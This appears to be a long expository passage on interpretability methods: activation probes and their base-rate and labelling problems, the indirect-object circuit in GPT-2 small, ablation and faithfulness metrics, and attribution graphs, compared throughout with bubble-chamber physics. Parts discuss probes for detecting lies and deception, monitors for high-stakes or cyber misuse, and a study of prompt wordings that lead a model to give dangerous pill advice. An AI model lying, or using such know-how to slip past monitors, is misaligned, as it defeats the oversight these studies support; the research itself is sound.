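Researchers often test probes on balanced datasets, which have equal numbers of positive and negative examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this with probes trained to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. On the balanced data, about 98% of the probe's alarms would be correct.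 If only one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. High-stakes conversations are probably much more common than that, but attempts at serious misuse may be that rare.

If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the probe's alarms to be right. Even if the probe raised no false alarms, a researcher would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless examples to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

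The Berkeley group had a similar problem, with 44,000 pions for every antiproton, and solved it by requiring signals from several counters. Developers can also combine detectors. If a second detector with the same error rates rechecked the 10,098 alarms and made its mistakes independently, about 98 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. But two detectors may well misclassify the same text, just as a shower of cosmic rays can set off two counters at once. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter that needs little compute and passing uncertain cases to a language model. This worked better than either method alone, which they take as a sign that the two make different mistakes.

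### Probes and counters

In principle, researchers can subtract the expected background of false alarms from a probe's total, as physicists do with counters. For 100 million interactions at the rates above, they would expect 999,900 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The 9,900 real cases caught would raise the total about ten standard deviations above that background.

This works only if they know the false-positive rate very precisely. If it were 1.01% instead of 1%, false alarms alone would produce the whole excess. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that routine updates to a model can change a probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while hardly affecting its AUROC. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. That is good enough for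 an alarm system, but here a 2% error in the rate would be twice the size of the excess. The Berkeley group could also make the antiprotons disappear by changing the magnet settings. A probe has no comparable setting that removes the real cases without changing the background.

The larger difference is in how each instrument comes to respond to a particular thing. Physicists knew from theory and earlier measurements which speeds would set off a Cherenkov counter. A probe is trained on examples that someone has labelled "yes" or "no", and it responds to whatever best separates the two groups. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers present as deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies.

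The labels thus largely determine what a probe can find. In the Apollo probe's training data, the statements are identical in both classes and only the instruction differs, so the probe may learn to detect that a model has been instructed to deceive, whether or not the model is deceiving. Careful labelling can rule out some alternative explanations of this kind. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes to detect sycophancy, which in their data means agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their negative examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify these.

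Researchers also decide which examples to leave out. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and removed those rated from 4 to 7. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also uses labels from a language model, and excludes passages the model left unlabelled from both training and evaluation. If these are the hardest passages to classify, the probes' scores will be too high. Researchers who keep the text can relabel it and train another probe, whereas particles that a trigger discards are never recorded.

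Some labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined an existing dataset of models that supposedly lied to avoid helping with dangerous requests. An automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels on the lies and 13% of those on the honest answers. If all of those labels are wrong, a perfect lie detector would get a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77 on this dataset.

Better labelling has limited use for lies. To label a false statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believed otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore include only lies that they have some other way of detecting.

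## A circuit scored over many prompts: indirect object identification in GPT-2

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not how the network uses it. Researchers who look for circuits try to explain the computation itself, as an attribution graph does for one prompt, but they score their explanation over many prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and reported a circuit that achieved 87% of the model's performance on one narrow task. This circuit is now the most studied in any language model, and much of that work concerns what the 87% means.

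### The task and the circuit

The task is to complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A logit is the network's raw score for a possible next token, and if one token's logit is *d* higher than another's, the first token is *e*ᵈ times as probable. They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

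A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does something like this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
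| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to locate the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers are disabled |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

In the example, information passes through the heads in three steps:

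1. At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads record the position of the first one.
2. At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads pick up this record and use it to reduce the name movers' attention to "John" (the S stands for "subject").
3. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The group worked backward from the output to find these heads. To test whether a head directly affected a later part of the network, they ran the model on a prompt but replaced the head's direct input to that part with the one it would give for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the connection mattered. They also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. When they replaced these heads' outputs with ones from a sentence in which the two names had swapped places in the first clause, the average logit difference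 fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". When they changed the repeated name but kept the positions, it fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting duplicates, a second "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

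### Ablation

To score a circuit, researchers have to disable, or "ablate", the rest of the network. Later parts of the network still take input from a disabled head, so researchers replace its output with another number. Suppose a head's output averages 5 over many similar prompts and is 7 on the current one. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 5, and resample ablation replaces it with the value from some other prompt, perhaps 4. A zero can disrupt later heads that normally receive something close to 5, whatever the prompt.

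Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, taking the averages from sentences with the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". This removes information that varies between these sentences, such as which name occurs twice, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore only has to choose between names.

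"Interpretability in the Wild" also left all the MLP layers running. The model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first, so the circuit's 26 attention heads are not enough by themselves.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F*(*C*) the average logit difference when everything outside *C* is ablated. *C* \ *K* is the circuit with a set of heads *K* ablated as well. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

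- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small for every subset *K* of *C*.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in *C*, there should be some set *K* of other heads in *C* for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

For their circuit, the faithfulness gap was 0.46. This is 13% of 3.56, and the other 87% is the published score.

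Completeness matters because networks often have redundant components. Suppose that either of two heads can produce a logit difference of 3 without the other. A circuit containing only the first head is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate that head in both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3. When the group ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

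The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test individually. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit did well on both. They then searched for the subsets with the largest gap and found some where it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference of 3.56. In the minimality test, every head made a difference of at least 1% of that 3.56 for some choice of *K*.

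"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the circuit that omits more of the mechanism. Ablating random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the search for damaging subsets gave similarly bad results for both circuits.

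The other two criteria can mislead as well. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván describe a toy network in which one node gives the right answer and two others always output +1 and −1. Removing either of these two spoils the answer, so both pass the minimality test, but removing them together changes nothing. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that common search methods miss alternative routes because removing one route has no visible effect while another still works. They recommend also starting from an altered prompt and restoring activations from the original one. Restoring either route then brings the behavior back, so the search finds both.

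### How the method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit again while varying the method. They found that the score depends on several choices:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
- Using more sentences to compute the averages raised the score. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.
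- Prompts that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") scored higher than prompts that name it second.
- Ablating heads at every token position, instead of treating each position separately as the circuit does, lowered the score.
- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and the median prompt then came out well above 100%.

The last result is the most damaging. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, but their test kept every connection between the selected heads, so the 87% is the score of a larger circuit than the one they described. Miller and colleagues consider ablating connections at specific positions the best test of the original hypothesis. A score of 130% is as far from the model's behavior as a score of 70%.

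Testing whole components can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for copying sequences in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected connections.

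Some of the other choices have no right answer because they change the question. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can also work out that a name should come next, while mean ablation takes that as given. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers built from known programs. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the correct circuit has to include the connection, but resample ablation replaces them with identical ones, so the correct circuit can leave it out. An earlier study had used circuits defined by zero ablation to grade three search methods that used resample ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Once Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and had all three methods test connections, each found exactly the correct circuit.

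### Errors that cancel

Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts even when the method was fixed. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that vary this much can still have a good average, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

| Prompt | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, circuit | Share recovered |
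|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 8.0 | 160% |
| B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| C | 3.0 | 4.2 | 140% |
| D | 2.0 | −1.0 | −50% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.05 | 87% |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 87%. But the circuit differs from the model by at least 40% on every prompt, and on prompt D it prefers the wrong name. The average size of its error is 2.55, or 73% of the model's average logit difference. A chosen example at least shows one prompt on which the explanation works, but it works on none of these. A longer run helps physicists with counters, but more prompts of the same kind would only measure the 87% more precisely and leave the individual errors as large as before.

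Averaging the percentages in the last column instead gives 69%. This method also has a problem. Suppose we add a fifth prompt on which the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01. The error is only 1.0, smaller than on any of the other four, but the share recovered is 10,100%, which raises the average to 2,075%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most extreme scores arise this way. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so no circuit had to fit several prompts at once, but the scores still varied greatly. The worst scores came mainly from prompts on which the model's own effect was close to zero, and the absolute errors on those prompts tended to be smaller than elsewhere. The pattern held for indirect object identification and two other tasks. Scores on a single prompt can also change erratically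 with circuit size. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections was off by about 27%, and a larger one was off by a factor of about 80.

This is a good explanation for the scores in the tens of thousands of percent. It is less convincing for the spread in the middle half of the prompts, which a few extreme values can't affect. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the absolute error on each prompt alongside the average.

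### One score for several mechanisms

Averaging over prompts also assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this is false. They mixed equal parts of two tasks, addition and entity binding, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model much larger than GPT-2 small. In entity binding, the model has to say what a box contains after reading a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". A score of 1 means that a circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The circuit found for addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit found for entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found from the mixture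 scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so its high score on the mixed data did not mean that it was one mechanism.

They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of each task, for instance by adding a third person to the sentence or using the passive voice, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. For indirect object identification, they compared 21 pairs of variants across three models. In only three pairs did each variant's circuit work on the other variant, and none of those three was in GPT-2 small. In 14 pairs only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in four neither did.

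Wu and colleagues also found different circuits for different templates, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Much of their evidence is that the circuits share few connections, which isn't enough on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models, using rare words for some and common words for others, and the circuits looked different but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. Their study varied the words and not the templates, so it doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, but it means researchers have to test each circuit on the other prompts, as Rai and colleagues did.

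### Testing circuits as hypotheses

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** after the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
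- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from transformers built from known programs, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x's in a sequence (built) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
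| Reversing a sequence (built) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in a function's documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuit for indirect object identification failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness. But they also found that it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The random circuits provide a background, much as untrained networks do for a probe. So Wang and colleagues had found parts of the model that matter for the task, though not the exact set that performs it.

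The equivalence test doesn't detect errors that cancel. The circuit in the made-up example scores higher than the model on prompts A and C and lower on B and D, so it would pass, given enough prompts like these. A circuit that recovered exactly 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would never score higher than the model and would fail. But for the comparison with random circuits, Shi and colleagues squared the error on each prompt before averaging, so errors could not cancel. They did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a faulty circuit.

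### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Because so many groups had used their own definitions of faithfulness, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a common benchmark for methods that find circuits. It covers four tasks, including indirect object identification, and fixes the alternative prompts that supply the replacement activations. It also has a private test set, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Faithfulness is

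*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. They measure *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and compute the area between the resulting curve and the line *f* = 1. A score of 0 is perfect. Scores above and below 1 both count as errors, so they can't cancel between circuit sizes.

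On GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. Scores still depended on the ablation used in the search. One method scored 0.03 with activations from the alternative prompts and 0.29 with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the benchmark itself uses the alternative prompts.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a later competition based on this benchmark, reports particularly good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable. A method can also be unstable in that it finds different circuits from different samples of the same prompts. Wu and colleagues reduced this instability by changing how they score connections.

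The original circuit is well known, which creates a problem for tests of AI agents that do interpretability research. An agent that reports the circuit may have remembered it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

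For most trained models, nobody knows the true circuit, so a benchmark can only measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behavior. Mueller and colleagues therefore also used a model that researchers had trained to perform indirect object identification with a known circuit, and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. The method that tests every connection directly had the best score on GPT-2 small, 0.02. On the known circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings, possibly because it was too slow to run on more than a few examples. A faster, approximate method scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small and had an AUROC of 0.81 on the known circuit.

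## Attribution graphs collected and counted in bulk

A circuit's score summarizes many prompts without showing what happened on each one. An attribution graph gives that detail, but only for a single prompt. Researchers could get both detail and coverage by making a graph for each of a thousand prompts and counting what they found, but reading the graphs is slow. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, usually has 600 to 5,000 features. An experienced reader needs about two hours to interpret one, so a thousand would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

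### How physicists automated the reading of film

Bubble-chamber groups had this problem on a larger scale. The large hydrogen chamber at Berkeley could take about a million photographs a year, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Luis Alvarez, who led the group that built it. Alvarez (1969), in *Recent Developments in Particle Physics*, describes how the work came to be divided:

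1. Trained scanners looked through the film and recorded the events that seemed interesting.
2. Measuring machines followed the tracks and recorded their positions. The first worked reliably in 1957, and about ten years later two faster machines measured 1.25 million events in a year.
3. A program tried different identities for the particles and kept those that conserved energy and momentum. By hand, a physicist could solve only a few such problems a day.
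4. Another program printed hundreds of histograms, and a physicist leafed through them looking for peaks.

With enough measured events, physicists could find particles that decay too quickly to leave a track. Alvarez's group studied collisions that produced a lambda and two pions. In the frame where the momenta add up to zero, let *W* be the total energy, and let *E* and *m* be the energy and mass of one pion. The other two particles then have a combined mass *M*, where

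*M*² = *W*² + *m*² − 2*WE*.

If the lambda and the second pion come from one short-lived particle, their combined mass *M* is nearly the same every time, so the energies of the first pion cluster around one value. Two graduate students, Stanley Wojcicki and Bill Graziano, plotted the energies by hand, because the histogram program did not exist yet, and found a peak that corresponded to a mass of 1,385 MeV. The new particle belongs to the family of ten that the omega-minus later completed. One photograph could not have revealed it, since the lambda and pion in any single event have some combined mass whether or not they came from one particle.

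Peaks can also appear by chance, and Alvarez distrusted the peaks that other physicists reported. At his suggestion, a colleague wrote a program that drew a hundred histograms from a smooth curve, each with as many events as the real one. Physicists then looked through the simulated histograms with the real one mixed in, and voted on which peaks seemed significant. The first experimenter to try this chose two of the simulated histograms and rejected his own. Another program simulated the measurements of whole events, so that the group could find out how often its analysis programs gave the wrong answer. Anyone who doubted a particular event could still check the photograph.

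### Grouping features by rules

Birardi and Paulo's method, first released in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, replaces the researcher's judgement with fixed rules based on how a feature behaves on several related prompts. On the Dallas prompt, for instance, one feature is most active at "is", which might mean only that it detects that word. A language model writes four or five prompts about the same concepts, and the researchers measure the feature on each. The feature peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so they label it "say capital".

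A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the prompts is named after that word. Other rules cover features that promote a word, features that respond to several related words, and features that are active throughout the prompt. Features with the same role and name form a group. Anyone can trace a label back to the threshold that produced it. But the researchers adjusted the thresholds on pilot graphs and did not test how much they affect the results. For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, which carry 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer. A handmade version has 21 features in five groups and carries 30%.

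To test the groups, they ran 44,596 swaps like the earlier one that replaced Texas with California, and checked whether the model gave the new entity's answer. As a control, they repeated the test with the same number of random features at each layer.

| Question | Pairs | Success, labelled groups | Success, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
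| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These are the best results over several attempts. A labelled swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, while the random features had three tries. If tries succeed independently, seven would raise the random rate to only about 2% for capitals and 17% for founders, so the extra attempts don't explain the gap. The features' overall importance doesn't explain it either, because swaps that used features chosen by influence, ignoring the labels, succeeded on only 4.2% of the capital pairs.

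The control also showed a weakness in the simpler test of checking only whether the original answer goes away. On three of the four kinds of question, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, so the random groups would have scored better on that test.

The rules did about as well as a person in the only available comparison. With Austin as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human-made groups 38 times. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so the groups for the starting states were automatic in both cases.

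A successful swap is good evidence that a group contains features for the right state or capital. It is weaker evidence about the connections between groups, which are what a graph adds to a list of features. A failed swap is even harder to interpret, because the rules, the graph or the transcoder could be at fault.

### Grouping features with language models

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, for all of the annotation. The model describes each feature from five examples of text that activate it, groups the descriptions, and then merges or drops groups that don't help. This costs about 5 cents for a graph pruned to 40 to 80 features, and about 60 cents for one with 585.

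They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated, using a language model as the judge. In the first test, the judge was given a description of a group and had to pick the group's member from ten features. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81–93% for automatic ones. In the second test, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group, and it scored 82% for human groups and 82–84% for automatic ones. Random groups scored 22% on the first test and 55% on the second. The first test favors the automatic groups because a language model formed them from the same kind of description that the judge was given. The second test is fairer, and human and automatic groups scored about the same on it.

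The researchers also tried 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others it missed a group that was present, and in the last the pruned graph contained no such features. In Field's terms, this is good world-to-head reliability, because the method nearly always found the step when it was there. But with only one graph that lacked the step, the test can't show how often the method would report a step that the model hadn't taken. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, which makes it unlikely that many of the 97 were spurious.

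Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use many prompts to group neurons. For each neuron, they measure how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. They choose the number of clusters by hand, then cluster neurons with similar profiles across all the prompts. Language models write the cluster labels.

Arora and colleagues applied this to about 150 versions of a prompt that can lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about pills. Earlier research had found success rates between 0% and 88.5%, depending on the wording. For each cluster, they calculated the correlation between its influence and the success rate across versions. They also switched each cluster off or doubled it on the original prompt, for which the model gave harmful advice 28% of the time without intervention.

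| Label of the cluster | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful advice, switched off | Harmful advice, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The correlation and the interventions agree for the first two clusters but not for two others. The "medication safety deflection" cluster had more influence on versions that produced less harmful advice, and its label suggests a safeguard, yet switching it off stopped the harmful advice completely. The "urgent medication reminders" cluster behaved the same way, and Arora and colleagues think it has more to do with following instructions in general. The disagreement may arise partly because they intervened on one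 prompt but calculated the correlation over all the prompts. Still, someone with only the counts from 150 graphs would have predicted the wrong effect for both of these clusters.

### Explaining failures on benchmarks

The Dallas question is a convenient test because researchers already know what they should find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 926 wrong answers that small Qwen3 models gave on four standard benchmarks. For each answer, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model toward the right answer. They traced the difference between the two tokens' logits to the words of the prompt and displayed the result as a heat map. If the heat map was uninformative, they used an attribution graph. Each node in the graph is the model's whole state for one token at one layer, so they didn't need a transcoder.

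The group found a usable pair of tokens for 17% of the failures on agent tasks, 20% in programming, 21% in following instructions and 41% in mathematics. The paper calls this the "clean case rate", which is the share of failures the group could try to explain, not the share it explained. Most of the other failures dropped out because no alternative token led the model to a correct answer. Even if every clean case had a good explanation, about four in five failures on three of the benchmarks would remain unexplained.

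Among the clean cases, the heat map was usually enough to explain the failures on those three benchmarks, but many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In a closer study of 57 clean cases, excluding the agent tasks, the heat map gave no clue in 23.

What counted as an explanation depended partly on the annotator. When two annotators first sorted the cases separately, they agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the programming cases. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of a set of programming cases. They could still agree on a wrong reading of the evidence, so these rates don't measure accuracy.

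Some of the explanations also add little. When asked for a travel plan without commas, the smallest model wrote a comma, and the heat map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against writing one. The annotators classified this as giving too little weight to a relevant word, the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. That nearly restates the failure, since a model that ignores an instruction has in some sense given it too little weight. The heat maps have more support from a causal test, in which hiding the highest-scoring words (1.7 on average) changed the wrong prediction in all 60 cases tested. The group compared this with two other attribution methods but not with hiding words at random.

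Tan and colleagues also looked for types of failure in the 23 graphs. They clustered the graphs once by how influence built up through the layers and once by where it came from, and the two sets of clusters matched no better than chance. The sample is small, and graphs may also be harder to combine than the photographs Alvarez's students worked with. The students could combine those because a pion's energy means the same thing in every event, but it isn't yet clear which measurement of a graph has that property.

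### Choosing which graphs to read

A language model that can label graphs cheaply can also search them. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 to annotate. A second model, GPT-5.4, rated the graphs on criteria the researchers had written, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten to read. They considered two of the ten interesting. In one, a highway "begins to follow the North" and the model continued with "Fork". The model may have been planning ahead, because features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model go on, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

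Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so two in 1,000 isn't an estimate of how often interesting graphs occur. The researchers could check a random sample of those 990, but it would have to be large. If they read 50 and found no interesting ones, the 990 could still include nearly 60, at 95% confidence.

The judge may also miss graphs of a kind that its criteria don't describe. Alvarez describes a similar case from 1956, when his group had no professional scanners and the physicists looked at the film themselves. They were recording only strange particles, but they kept noticing a negative track that stopped and led to a short muon track of nearly constant length, often after a gap of some millimetres. Nobody had seen anything like these events before, so the physicists had assumed that the tracks were unrelated and passed over many of them. In these events, a muon and a hydrogen nucleus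 drifted together as a neutral atom, which leaves no track. The muon then bound that nucleus to another so closely that the two fused, and the fusion threw the muon out again.

Alvarez attributes this discovery partly to physicists doing their own scanning, which they had stopped doing by 1968. Galison writes that bubble-chamber physicists argued over how to divide such work between physicists, technicians and machines, and saw it as a question about what a physicist is. A scanner trained to find strange particles would have had no reason to report the gaps, and a language model given a list of criteria is in a similar position. Researchers can search the same prompts again with new criteria, but they need a reason to, and the physicists had one only because they had been looking at the film themselves.

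### Error rates for single graphs

None of these studies measures how often the explanation read from a single graph is wrong. The swaps come closest among the annotation studies, but they test groups of features, not the whole explanation.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, do report error rates for single graphs, but for a different question: whether a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong. They made a graph for each of about 290,000 steps written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and trained a classifier to predict errors from measurements of each graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. The classifier's AUROC was 0.92 for arithmetic, 0.76 for logic and 0.70 for word problems, while linear probes on the model's activations scored between 0.53 and 0.56. The classifier trained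 on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on word problems, so it had not learned a general sign of faulty reasoning.

To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, the classifier also has to flag 37% of the correct steps. Because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, about 3% of the steps it flags would be errors. More importantly, these figures describe errors in the model's reasoning, not in the graphs. A graph can correctly explain why the model made a mistake or misrepresent a step that the model got right. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) instead tests whether the written reasoning is faithful, using graphs built for whole sentences of it.

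Alvarez's group could measure its programs' mistakes because it could simulate events whose correct interpretation it knew. Interpretability researchers could start by running an annotation method on graphs from the small transformers that others have built from known programs, and counting how often the labels describe the wrong computation. This would be harder for a model like Gemma. Physicists could simulate realistic events because they knew how particles bend and slow down in liquid hydrogen, but nobody knows enough about how a trained language model computes to simulate realistic graphs with known answers.

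## Whether a single convincing case is a hidden statistical argument

An error rate is clearly relevant when a program labels thousands of events or graphs. In *Golden Events and Statistics* (1999), the philosopher Kent Staley argued that golden events involve statistics too, even though the physicists who present such an event think it needs no further data. A photograph persuades physicists only if known processes would very rarely produce one like it, which is a statistical claim.

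The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Staley's conclusion that physicists in both the image and logic traditions had "a shared commitment to a statistical form of experimental argument". This challenges Galison's account of how groups of physicists communicate, as well as his labels for the two traditions. In his outline of the book, he compares these groups to peoples who trade without a common language and develop a pidgin, a simplified language for trading. One of his examples is the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, where physicists and electrical engineers could barely communicate at first and slowly worked out a shared way of designing circuits. If image and logic physicists already argued in the same way, they didn't need a pidgin to discuss evidence.

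### The expected background

Suppose a group takes *N* photographs, and each has a probability *p* of containing a background event that looks just like the golden event. The expected number of such events is *b* = *Np*. The chance that no photograph contains one is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is very close to *e*⁻ᵇ when *p* is small. So the chance of at least one is

1 − *e*⁻ᵇ.

For 100,000 photographs and a probability of one in a million, *b* is 0.1 and the chance is about 9.5%. If the probability is one in a billion, *b* is 0.0001 and the chance is 0.01%.

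This is the chance that background produces such a picture, not the chance that a given picture is background. To get from one to the other, we also need the number of real events, *s*, that the group should expect if the particle exists. Seeing exactly one event then multiplies the odds that the particle exists by

(1 + *s*/*b*)*e*⁻ˢ.

The last column of the table assumes that *s* is 1.

| Chance of background per photograph | Expected background *b* | Chance of at least one | Odds multiplied by |
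|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.74 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4 |
| One in a billion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | about 3,700 |

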